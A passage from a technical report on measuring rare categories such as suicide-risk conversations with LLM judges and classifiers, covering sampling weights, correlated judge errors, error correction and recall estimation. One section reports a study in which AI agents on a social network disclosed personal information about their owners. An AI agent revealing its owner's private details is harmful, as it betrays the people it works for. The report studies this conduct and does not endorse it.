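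A sample of 2,900 conversations is realistic for Ash, since it is about three times the 944 that clinicians had already reviewed across the two parts of the study. Ash's prevalence is high because people use the app to talk about their mental health. In a general chatbot, a category might make up 0.01% of conversations, and the sample would need to be about 290,000. Reading that many at three minutes each would take 14,500 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. Sampling conversations more heavily when a classifier scores them as risky, as Pinterest does in its daily measurement of rare policy violations, can considerably reduce the number that need to be read.

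At 0.01% prevalence, precision would also fall, from 55% to 1.2% even with perfect recall. A million conversations would contain 100 true cases, and the same false positive rate of 0.84% would add about 8,400 false flags. That rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, but it would have to be about 84 times lower for half of the flags to be correct.

### Four votes from the same judge

Running a yes-or-no judge several times and counting the votes gives researchers a threshold they can adjust. The table shows how the two rules treat conversations that the judge flags with different probabilities, assuming that each run is a separate random draw:

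| Chance of a flag in each run | At least 1 vote in 4 | At least 3 votes in 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% | 95% |
| 50% | 94% | 31% |
| 20% | 59% | 3% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Requiring three votes removes most of the doubtful conversations while keeping nearly all that the judge flags consistently. In the Ash audit, the share of reviewed conversations that were true cases rose from 16% in September to 51% in December. The threshold also explains most of the fall in flags, because only 258 of September's 576 flagged conversations had three or more votes, compared with 224 in December. Confirmed cases fell from 45 to 35, which may be partly chance, but December could also have had true cases with one or two votes that nobody reviewed.

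Four votes from the same judge are not independent evidence. Suppose the judge misses 20% of true cases in each run. All four runs would miss only 0.16% of cases if the misses were independent, but still 20% if the judge misread the same conversations every time. It might repeatedly misread a conversation in which the user denies suicidal intent, because every run uses the same prompt.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes random changes between runs from systematic bias, which remains after averaging. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes such bias even in judges whose repeated answers had a reliability above 0.95. The order of the two responses they were comparing strongly influenced their choice. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". It also found that 38–100% of the variation between runs came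 from the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Whether a borderline conversation gets one vote or three may therefore depend partly on that setting.

Using different models helps, but less than the number of models suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is approximately

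effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.2. The same formula can be applied to repeated runs. If the errors in four runs had a correlation of 0.8, the runs would be worth about 1.2 votes.

More capable models do not necessarily make more independent mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Adding five smaller open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent from 1.9 independent votes to 3.8, and its majority-vote accuracy from 90% to 91.5%.

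These experiments did not include conversations about suicide, where the correlations could be different. They also measured how well judges make decisions together, while an audit for missed cases can send a conversation to a psychologist if any one judge flags it. In such an audit, adding a second judge with a different model and prompt would probably find more missed cases than running the first judge a fifth time.

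## Pinterest's daily measurement of rare policy violations

When only one conversation in 1,000 belongs to a category, reviewers have to read an average of 1,000 random conversations to find each true case. Pinterest has the same problem with posts that break its content rules. Each day, it estimates how common these posts are by having a language model label a sample, typically 10,000 to 100,000 posts per policy. Dobi and colleagues explain Pinterest's sampling and error correction in far more detail than OpenAI or Anthropic has given about their own, and most of the method would work equally well for conversations. Meta also samples what its users see, but for the rarest violations it can give only an upper limit on how common they are.

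Pinterest counts views, so a post that 1,000 people see counts 1,000 times. A chatbot company could count each conversation once, or weight it by its number of messages to estimate the share of messages in sensitive conversations. To count users, it would have to sample users first and then their conversations. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because Pinterest sends some of its sampled posts to human reviewers, while nobody at Anthropic could read the 1.5 million conversations in its disempowerment study.

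### How the sampling works

Pinterest's safety models give each post a risk score. The score affects a post's chance of entering the sample, but the judge alone decides whether the post is a violation. Each post j has a sampling weight

w<sub>j</sub> = C<sub>j</sub><sup>ν</sup> × (s<sub>j</sub><sup>γ</sup> + ε),

where

- C<sub>j</sub> is the number of views the post received that day;
- s<sub>j</sub> is its risk score;
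- ν (nu) sets how strongly views affect the weight, with 0 meaning not at all;
- γ (gamma) does the same for the risk score;
- ε (epsilon) is a small positive number that gives every post some chance of selection, however low its score.

Pinterest sets both ν and γ to 1. The chance p<sub>j</sub> that a single draw selects post j is its weight divided by the total weight of all posts. After the judge has labelled the sample, Pinterest calculates

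estimated prevalence = Σ(C<sub>j</sub>Y<sub>j</sub> / p<sub>j</sub>) / Σ(C<sub>j</sub> / p<sub>j</sub>).

Both sums cover the sampled posts, and Y<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the judge labels the post a violation and 0 otherwise. Dividing by p<sub>j</sub> corrects for the uneven sampling. If one post was ten times as likely to enter the sample as another with the same number of views, it counts a tenth as much.

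Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations in a day, each counted once. A risk model gives 10,000 of them a score of 0.99 and the other 990,000 a score of 0.01. If γ is 1 and ε is negligible, the two groups have the same total weight, so a sample of 1,000 contains about 500 from each. Each sampled high-score conversation then represents 20 in its group, and each low-score one represents 1,980. If the judge labels 50 high-score conversations as sensitive and no low-score ones, the estimate is 50 × 20 = 1,000 sensitive conversations, or 0.1%. At that prevalence, a uniform random sample of 1,000 would contain about one sensitive conversation.

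Anthropic's screener also used a small model to choose what the judge would read, but the judge had no chance of reading the 92.65% of conversations that the screener dropped. If the judge had also read a small random sample of those, the researchers could have estimated how many severe ratings the main count missed.

Unequal weights can make an estimate unstable. If one of the 500 low-score conversations had also been sensitive, the estimate would have jumped from 1,000 to 2,980. Pinterest monitors this with the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision:

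effective sample size = (Σa<sub>j</sub>)² / Σa<sub>j</sub>², where a<sub>j</sub> = C<sub>j</sub> / p<sub>j</sub>.

The effective sample size here is about 510, although the judge labelled 1,000 conversations. This number is misleading on its own because it doesn't reflect how many true cases the sample contains. The sample has about 50 times as many sensitive conversations as a uniform random sample of 1,000 would, even though its effective size is only about half as large. Pinterest therefore also tracks how many sampled posts the judge labels as violations.

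### What the weighting gains

In three policy areas, weighting by risk score as well as views gave Pinterest 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many positive labels from the same number of sampled posts. The judge's false positives are mostly borderline posts, which probably have high risk scores too, so the weighting probably increased false positives along with true ones. Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much more precise the estimates became.

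Dobi and colleagues provide a fuller test in a simulation of 300,000 artificial posts, of which about 0.5% were violations. They repeatedly drew samples of 10,000 with different values of γ:

| γ | Width of the 95% interval, compared with γ = 0 | Effective sample size per label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk score ignored) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 2 | about 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 4 | about 1.6 | 0.01 |

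Moderate weighting made the interval 46% narrower, which would otherwise have required about 3.4 times as many labels. Extreme weighting made the interval wider than sampling without the score did. A post that scores 0.9 is nine times as likely to enter the sample as one with the same views that scores 0.1 when γ is 1, and 6,561 times as likely when γ is 4. When γ is 4, the sample contains many violations, but a few low-scoring posts have such large weights that they dominate the estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that produces enough positives.

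They also tested what happens when the risk score becomes worse at distinguishing violations from other posts. The interval widened by 27% with a moderately degraded score and by 63% with a severely degraded one. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value in both cases, because the reweighting does not depend on the score being accurate.

An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong on most days. Suppose the chatbot had another 400 sensitive conversations among the 990,000 with low scores. A sample of 500 from that group would miss all of them 82% of the time, making the estimate 400 too low. When the sample included any, the estimate would usually be almost 1,600 too high. On days when the sample missed them all, the calculated interval would not account for them. A larger ε would help by adding more low-score conversations to the sample.

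Another safeguard is to divide the items into groups, fix the number of labels for each, and use the risk score only within groups. This gives some protection against a poor score, but it can make sampling less efficient when the score is good. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) reports that combining groups with score weighting was about 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling on a breast cancer dataset, where score weighting alone did slightly worse than random sampling. On a set of handwritten digits, the combination was 2.2 times as efficient as random sampling, while score weighting alone was 3.4 times as efficient.

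### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Reweighting corrects for how Pinterest chose the posts, but it does nothing about posts that the judge labels wrongly. Let a be the apparent prevalence, θ (theta) the true prevalence, r the judge's recall and f its false positive rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction comes from rearranging the formula for apparent prevalence:

a = rθ + f(1 − θ)

a = f + (r − f)θ

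θ = (a − f) / (r − f)

In this report's first example, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flagged 1.089% of conversations. The correction gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is the true prevalence of 0.1%.

The same formula shows how far an uncorrected count is from the truth, as a proportion of the true prevalence:

(a − θ) / θ = f/θ − (1 − r + f).

In the relative error of a prevalence estimate, only the false positive rate is divided by the prevalence, so false flags matter more than missed cases in rare categories. A judge with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate overcounts violations by 90% when their prevalence is 0.1% and by 990% when it is 0.01%.

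The corrected prevalence is also much more sensitive to errors in the false positive rate than to errors in recall. For the same judge at a prevalence of 0.1%, overestimating recall by five percentage points changes the corrected prevalence by about 5%, while an error of 0.05 percentage points in the false positive rate changes it by 56%. Pinterest therefore bases the size of its validation samples on how many non-violating posts it needs.

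Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. It applies the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the difference between the judge's results and human reviewers' results approaches the smallest change the measurement is meant to detect.

Researchers can check the first condition by labelling a few hundred randomly chosen flagged conversations to measure precision, the share of flags that are correct. For a rare category, the false positive rate divided by the measured prevalence is almost exactly the share of flags that are false, so Pinterest's rule means correcting the count when precision falls below about 90%. Checking the false positive rate directly would take many more labels. If the measured prevalence were 0.2%, showing that the rate was below 0.02% would take about 15,000 harmless conversations without a single false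 flag. The judge in the Ash audit had a measured precision of 55%, so its count would clearly need the correction.

The error rates must describe the same mix of items as the count. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless role-plays but only 0.02% of other harmless conversations, and role-plays make up 5% of traffic. Its overall false positive rate is about 0.12%. If sampling by risk score makes role-plays half of the validation sample, the unweighted rate in that sample is 1%, more than eight times too high. Pinterest avoids this bias by sending a random part of its daily sample to human reviewers and weighting the results by 1/p<sub>j</sub>, as it does for the prevalence estimate.

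A set of carefully chosen examples cannot replace this sample. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes an expert-labelled set for adult content that deliberately balances violations and other posts and covers many kinds of content. The false positive rates of the models tested on it ranged from 0.5 percentage points below a single human reviewer's to 57 points above. Such comparisons are useful for choosing a judge, but they give little indication of whether the rate on ordinary posts is 0.1% or 0.2%.

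Human reviewers also make mistakes on such sets. In one policy area, a single reviewer's false positive rate was 2.7 percentage points higher than that of a majority vote of three model runs, so the reviewer wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the non-violating posts. If 0.1% of ordinary posts violated the policy, a reviewer with that false positive rate would be wrong in at least 96% of their flags.

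Error rates from the right sample are still averages, and they can mislead researchers who compare groups. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) reports that a model's errors varied with a comment's position in an online discussion, and that the standard correction more than doubled a false trend.

### The smallest change that the count can detect

Pinterest looks for trends by comparing seven-day averages. If each daily estimate has a standard error of σ and the days are independent, the difference between two non-overlapping weekly averages has a standard error of σ√(2/7). A change must be about 2.8 times that, or 1.5σ, to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. This is about 76% of a daily estimate's 95% margin of error.

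| Policy area | Posts labelled per day | Smallest detectable change, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 5.0% |

Area C has the fewest labels but the smallest detectable change, because precision also depends on how common violations are and how well the risk score identifies them.

For a chatbot category with a prevalence of 0.1%, detecting a 10% change between two weeks would take about 224 true cases a day. Finding that many in an equal-chance sample would mean labelling about 224,000 conversations daily. A language model could do the labelling, and weighting the sample by score would reduce the number of conversations needed.

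These calculations include only sampling error. Dobi and colleagues report that, in many policy areas, the judge's decisions and changes in what people post contribute more to daily movements than sampling error does. Before accepting an unusual change reported by Pinterest's system as real, the team has the judge label the same posts again and sends the positives that most affect the estimate to experts.

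Pinterest also uses its daily labels to compare versions of its product. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the prevalence within each band of risk scores, then applies those estimates to the mix of scores that each group of users sees. This avoids labelling a new sample for every experiment. In about 300 checks, the 95% interval contained the estimate from fresh labels 92% of the time.

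The shortcut is less reliable when an experiment acts on the risk score itself. In one test, Pinterest removed posts with high scores. Prevalence fell by 0.70 percentage points according to fresh labels, but by 1.03 points according to the score-based method. In a second category, the estimates were 0.31 and 0.49 points. A chatbot company could overestimate its progress in the same way if it trained a model to avoid high scores from a risk classifier and then used those scores to measure the improvement. Xu and colleagues also point out that errors in the judge's labels affect both methods, so comparing the two would not reveal those errors.

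### Estimating the recall of a conversation classifier

Researchers can also estimate a classifier's recall by sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately. Suppose a classifier flags 2,000 of 1,000,000 conversations, and people label part of each group:

| | Conversations | Labelled | True cases found | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 400 | 200 | 1,000 |
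| Not flagged | 998,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 499 |

The classifier found an estimated 1,000 of 1,499 true cases, so its recall is about 67%. But the figure of 499 missed cases is extrapolated from one missed case in a sample of 2,000 conversations. The exact 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.0013% to 0.28%, or from 13 to almost 2,800 missed cases, so recall could be anywhere from about 26% to 99%.

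Estimated recall would have been 100% if the labellers had found no missed cases, and 50% if they had found two. Webber, who studied searches for legal documents, points out in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) that people who evaluate their own systems therefore have a reason to label fewer unflagged items. A smaller sample is less likely to contain a missed case, so the system is more likely to appear perfect.

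The usual formula for a confidence interval, which assumes symmetrical errors, also fails here. It gives a range of about 23% to 110%, but recall cannot exceed 100%. Webber recommends calculating which numbers of true cases in each group are plausible given the sample, then simulating recall from those numbers. In this example, that gives a range of about 30% to 95%.

Labelling all 2,000 flagged conversations would barely narrow the range, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged ones. Webber found that using about 80% of the labels on unflagged conversations usually works well, although it makes the estimate of precision less certain.

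Even so, sampling the two groups separately saves only about 30% of the labelling. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) show in *Needle in a Haystack* that with simple random sampling, the variance of estimated recall is recall × (1 − recall) / (number of labels × prevalence). Estimating this classifier's recall to within ten percentage points would therefore require about 57,000 random conversations. Sampling the flagged and unflagged groups separately reduces this only to about 40,000, because the labellers still have to find about 20 missed cases among the unflagged conversations.

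Labelling mistakes can also distort the recall estimate. If readers wrongly mark one harmless conversation in 1,000 as a true case, they will find about two false "misses" among the 2,000 unflagged conversations. These would add almost 1,000 to the estimated number of missed cases and reduce estimated recall from 67% to 40%. A second reader should therefore check every apparent miss.

Labellers can also overlook true cases. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* when calculating how many records of AI agents' work people need to read. To show that fewer than 5% of records contain a flaw, people who notice every flaw would need to read about 60 records without finding one. If they notice only 80% of flaws, they would need to read about 75.

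### Sampling just below the threshold

If a classifier gives scores, researchers can look for missed cases where they seem most likely. Suppose the classifier missed 500 cases, and the researchers can label 2,000 unflagged conversations. They could spread the labels evenly, or label 1,000 of the 18,000 conversations that scored just below the threshold and 1,000 of the other 980,000. The benefit depends on where the missed cases are:

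| Location of the 500 missed cases | Standard error with labels spread evenly | Standard error with half the labels near the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 450 near the threshold, 50 elsewhere | about 500 | about 240 |
| 50 near the threshold, 450 elsewhere | about 500 | about 660 |

In the first situation, sampling near the threshold roughly halves the standard error, which would otherwise take more than four times as many labels. In the second, it makes the estimate worse because the researchers used half of their labels where there is little to find.

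*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) gives an example of the first situation. It tested a model that finds paragraphs about wages in notes from meetings with businesses. Compared with random sampling, labelling 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. The score suited this method because low-scoring paragraphs were very rarely about wages. Wages were also a fairly common subject, and the model selected 7% of paragraphs even with a high threshold.

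In *Low-Shot Validation*, Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) worked with image categories that made up 0.1% of the data or less. They first chose images to label only from those with the highest scores, then gradually included lower scores. They acknowledge that this can undercount missed cases, but found that the gain in precision was worth it. The same approach could be a serious mistake for conversations. If researchers labelled only the 18,000 conversations near the threshold in the second situation, they would estimate 50 missed cases and a recall of about 95%, when the true recall was 67%.

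Borderline cases probably score just below the threshold, but a classifier may give a very low score to a case it completely fails to recognise. The Ash user who wrote about self-harm in a private code of shapes and colours is a likely example. To find such cases, researchers could take extra samples from conversations that a different classifier rates as risky.

Even when most missed cases are near the threshold, a small sample of the remaining conversations cannot rule out many more missed cases among them. If none of the 1,000 conversations labeled from the other 980,000 were true cases, the upper bound from the rule of three would still be 2,940 true cases in that group. Recall could then be as low as 23%.

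Ruling out so many missed cases requires far more labels, which may be practical only if a model does the labeling. *Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) used a model to find crashes involving pregnant people in 5,018,079 Texas police reports. A keyword search selected 6,840 reports, and the model confirmed 5,333 of them. The model also labeled 499,306 of the remaining reports, so each labeled report represented only about ten of them. After correcting for errors, Rafe and Das estimated 5,467 crashes with a documented pregnancy, or about 0.1% of reports (95% interval 5,306 to 5,577).

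The corrected total is only 134 higher than the number the model confirmed, which suggests that the keyword search missed few cases. But a model used this way must make almost no false detections. If it wrongly detected a pregnancy in one in 10,000 of the remaining reports, and nobody checked those detections, it would add about 500 cases to the estimate. A written mention of pregnancy is also much easier to recognise than a veiled reference to suicide, so for suicide risk, experts would need to check the cases a model found among unflagged conversations.

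## When correcting a count for classifier error works and when it fails

The Rogan–Gladen correction subtracts the expected false flags from a count and then adjusts for missed cases. When a category is rare, the result depends heavily on the false positive rate used in the subtraction. Suppose a classifier with 90% recall flags 0.19% of conversations. The corrected prevalence is 0.10% if the false positive rate is 0.10%, but 0.045% if the rate is 0.15%. At a rate of 0.20%, the corrected prevalence falls slightly below zero, which is impossible.

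Telling these rates apart takes a lot of human labelling. If the classifier flags ten of 10,000 conversations that people labelled harmless, the 95% interval for its false positive rate is about 0.05% to 0.18%, and the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.16%.

### Uncertainty from the calibration set

An interval that treats the measured error rates as exact will be far too narrow. Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty in those rates by adding three sources of variance:

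variance = [a(1 − a)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m<sub>0</sub> + θ² r(1 − r)/m<sub>1</sub>] / (r − f)²

As before, a is the apparent prevalence, θ the true prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate. The classifier labels n conversations, and the calibration set contains m<sub>0</sub> harmless conversations and m<sub>1</sub> true cases.

Suppose the classifier in the example labels a million conversations, and the calibration set has 10,000 harmless conversations and 100 true cases. The harmless conversations account for 97% of the variance, and the 95% margin of error is ±0.07 percentage points around an estimate of 0.10%. Running the classifier on ten million conversations would barely change the margin. With 1,000 harmless conversations in the calibration set, it would be ±0.22 points, and with 100,000 it would be ±0.025.

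A calibration set with no false flags needs special treatment. If the classifier flagged none of 500 harmless conversations, a simple calculation would put the false positive rate at exactly zero and the prevalence at 0.21%. Lee and colleagues add one imaginary correct label and one imaginary error to each half of the calibration set, which makes the false positive rate 1 in 502. Their interval for the prevalence then runs from 0 to about 0.4%, which fairly reflects how little can be learned from 500 conversations.

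They also work out how to divide a fixed number of human labels between harmless conversations and true cases. The best ratio of harmless to true is approximately (1/a − 1) × √(f / (1 − r)), which is about 50 to 1 in the example. The exact optimum is nearer 100 to 1, because the formula uses the apparent prevalence, which here is almost twice the true one. An equal split, which researchers might choose by default, would make the interval about 40% wider for the same 10,000 labels.

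In simulations with 200 calibration labels, these intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. But the lowest nonzero true rate in those simulations was 5%, so they are weak evidence of how the intervals perform for a category with a true rate of 0.1%.

Researchers could also ignore the classifier and estimate the count by having people label a random sample. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the corrected count is more precise than this estimate. For a rare category, the condition is roughly that recall multiplied by precision exceeds one half. The classifier in the example doesn't meet it, since 0.90 × 0.47 is about 0.42. The judge in the Ash audit barely does, if its measured recall of 100% and precision of 55% are right. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot responses, and none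 met the condition.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference does not require separate estimates of recall and the false positive rate. People label a random sample of conversations, and researchers subtract the classifier's average error in that sample from the full count:

estimate = share flagged overall − (share flagged in the sample − share of true cases in the sample)

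Suppose the classifier flags 0.19% of a million conversations. People label 10,000 of them at random and find 11 true cases. The classifier flagged 21 conversations in this sample, 10 of them correctly. It therefore overcounted by 21 − 11 = 10 in 10,000, or 0.10 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 0.19% − 0.10% = 0.09%.

The human labels alone would have given 0.11%. The estimate is lower because the classifier flagged 0.21% of the sample but only 0.19% of all conversations, which suggests that the sample contained slightly more true cases than usual. But about half of the flags are wrong, so adjusting by the full difference goes too far. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts by a fraction λ (lambda) of it:

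estimate = share of true cases in the sample + λ × (share flagged overall − share flagged in the sample)

Setting λ to 0 removes the classifier's influence, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. For a rare category, the best λ is close to the classifier's precision. Here the precision is 10/21, or 0.48, which gives an estimate of 0.10%. On the same sample, the Rogan–Gladen correction is equivalent to setting λ to 1/(r − f), or about 1.1, so it adjusts further than ordinary prediction-powered inference and gives 0.088%.

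Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance, provided the human labels come from a random sample. Their formulas give the following 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for a prevalence of 0.1%, a recall of 90% and 10,000 human labels:

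| False positive rate | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered inference | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | ±0.062 | ±0.22 | ±0.20 | ±0.060 |
| 0.1% | ±0.062 | ±0.073 | ±0.066 | ±0.047 |
| 0.01% | ±0.062 | ±0.031 | ±0.028 | ±0.028 |

With a false positive rate of 1%, a Rogan–Gladen estimate is less than a third as precise as one that ignores the classifier. PPI++ avoids this by giving a poor classifier little weight. With a very good classifier, the choice of method hardly matters. These margins are approximate, since 10,000 conversations would contain only about ten true cases, and Chen and colleagues simulated only prevalences between 10% and 90%.

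They also compared the methods on real votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using human labels for a tenth of the comparisons. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27–30 points wide with PPI++ and 76–96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, which is almost useless for a percentage between 0 and 100. But the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given intervals about 24–26 points wide, so PPI++ did well here mainly by limiting the harm from weak judges.

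Rogan–Gladen works better than prediction-powered inference when the calibration set is enriched with true cases. Suppose people label 500 true cases and 500 harmless conversations, and the classifier flags 450 of the true cases and none of the others. It then undercounts prevalence in this set by five percentage points. Prediction-powered inference would add those five points to the classifier's raw rate of 0.19% and report a prevalence of about 5%, fifty times the truth. Rogan–Gladen measures the error rates separately for true cases and harmless conversations, so the proportion of each does not affect its estimate. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, changing this proportion biased prediction-powered inference but not Rogan–Gladen. Researchers can still use prediction-powered inference with an enriched sample if they know each conversation's chance of selection and weight the labels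 accordingly, as Pinterest does.

### One calibration set for several models

Because Rogan–Gladen needs only two error rates, it is tempting to measure them once and apply them to every model a judge evaluates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate:

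| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration set | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration sets | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate calibration sets | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction multiplied the error by about 2.2 with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.6 with Gemma 4. Its 95% intervals ruled out Gemma 3 being better. With separate calibration sets, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were so wide that they ruled out almost nothing. PPI++ gave the correct direction but overestimated the lead.

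The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as its recall minus its false positive rate, which was 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers but 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. Rogan–Gladen divides by this number, so a small value magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Fiedler recommends reporting it for each model, along with the difference between models. These figures can warn of a problem, but a shared set can still be unsafe when they look reassuring. On mathematics questions, the differences between the models were small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 5.7 and 8.9 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead.

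Fiedler's measure provides very little information about rare tags because, like balanced accuracy, it gives a point of recall the same weight as a point of false positive rate. Comparing the false positive rate with the apparent prevalence, as Pinterest does, is more informative.

A shared calibration set could also mislead a company that compares an old chatbot with a new one. Suppose a grader catches 90% of bad responses from either model and wrongly marks 5% of the old model's good responses as bad. The new model fails 2% of the time, and its style is easier to grade, so the grader wrongly marks only 3% of its good responses. The measured failure rate will then be 4.7%. Correcting this with the old model's error rates gives −0.3%, and the company might conclude that the new model never fails.

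Reusing human labels for a new judge is safer, because the researchers can run the new judge on the same labelled conversations and measure its error rates.

### Police logs: better totals, unreliable labels

In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) estimated how many police incidents in one part of the UK involved people with signs of four problems. They used a small Llama model, which they could run inside a secure research environment, to label 2,977 incident logs. They split the logs into 3,850 segments, and the model labelled each segment five times for each problem.

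One person then checked the labels on 250 segments. In each of 10,000 simulations, the researchers resampled these 250 segments, calculated how often each type of label needed changing, and changed labels across all the logs at those rates. This gave a corrected total and an interval:

| Signs of | Incidents according to the model | After correction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4–26.7% |
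| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7–6.5% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3–10.3% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1–4.0% |

The model had labelled hotel stays as homelessness, hospital visits as mental ill health and drinking as drug use. The corrected totals are much more believable than the originals because these mistakes were common enough for the reviewer to estimate their frequency, and the reviewed segments came from the same logs as the totals. The correction would not transfer to another police force, where the same label might be right more or less often.

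The correction does not show which labels are wrong. The model labelled 380 incidents as showing signs of substance misuse, and the corrected total was 150, but the calculation can't identify which incidents are real cases. Relins and Birks conclude that the labels should not be trusted for individual incidents. Similarly, a chatbot company can use a corrected count to support a published rate, but the correction doesn't make the flags suitable for choosing whom to contact or which conversations to train on.

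The intervals are probably too narrow. For homelessness, the reviewer agreed with all 171 "no evidence" labels. Resampling 171 correct labels never produces an incorrect one, so the model's miss rate was zero in all 10,000 simulations. By the rule of three, the miss rate could be as high as 1.8%, which could add nearly 50 incidents to the estimated 87. The reviewer also saw the model's labels, which may have influenced borderline decisions, but those matter less here than the obvious mistakes about hotels and hospitals.

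### Disclosures by AI agents

In Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, the category was posts in which an AI agent reveals personal information about its owner. The researchers ran Claude Haiku on 44,588 posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It flagged 9,601 posts and rated its confidence in each flag. Two of the authors checked 600 flagged posts and 361 others:

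| Claude Haiku's label | Posts | Checked | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, high confidence | 6,220 | 376 | 45 (12.0%) |
| Disclosure, medium confidence | 3,381 | 224 | 92 (41.1%) |
| No disclosure | 33,480 | 361 | 6 (1.7%) |

Precision across the 600 posts was 77.2%. Luo and colleagues counted only the high-confidence flags, which gave a rate of 14.0% of posts, and called this conservative. Their own checks support that, because applying the error rates in the table to all the posts gives about 8,000 real disclosures, or 18% of posts. The high-confidence flags included roughly two thirds of these disclosures.

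The paper's 1.7% "false negative rate" is the share of unflagged posts that were disclosures. The term usually means the share of true cases missed, which was about 7% for Claude Haiku even with all flags included, because a small share of 33,480 posts is still more than 500. The gap between the two measures could be much larger in a rarer category.

Luo and colleagues also found that agents that wrote more like their owners were more likely to reveal something about them. The chance of a disclosure was 1.32 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of similarity. They used simulations to check that classification errors did not explain this, but a simulation that assumes the same error rates for every agent cannot detect errors that depend on similarity. Claude Haiku's high-confidence flags had a false positive rate of about 2%. With about four posts per agent, a rate of 2.5%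 among agents one standard deviation more similar to their owners could produce most of the reported difference. Measuring precision separately for agents with high and low similarity would test this.

### A count of zero

No formula can correct a count from a classifier that never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* reports that the automated check on an ordering agent passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while human reviewers found 23 defects. When the apparent prevalence is zero, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero if the false positive rate is zero and negative otherwise.

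The paper's conclusion that a zero count places no limit on the true rate is correct only when recall is unknown. If the check were known to catch 20% of defective conversations, finding none in 100 would suggest that at most about 15% were defective. The paper's recall figure of about 20% can't be used for this calculation because it is the share of recurring problems that the check caught, not the share of defective conversations. The check caught none of the 23 defects in this batch, and if its true recall is zero, any number of defects is possible.

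The language model behind the check had flagged many of the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. But the notes didn't affect the final pass-or-fail result, which depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules. A sudden zero in a safety statistic could have a similar cause. Reading some conversations and tracing what happened to their labels would show whether it does.

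When the check does flag something, low recall makes the corrected rate very uncertain. If it flagged 10% of conversations with a recall of 20%, the true rate would be 50% if there were no false positives, but 33% if the false positive rate were 5%. The researchers had not measured the false positive rate.

### Errors that vary with content

A correction works only if the error rates hold in the population the researchers are counting. If they compare groups, the rates must also hold within each group. Suppose signs of suicide risk are equally common in English and in other languages, but a classifier with 90% recall makes more false flags in the other languages:

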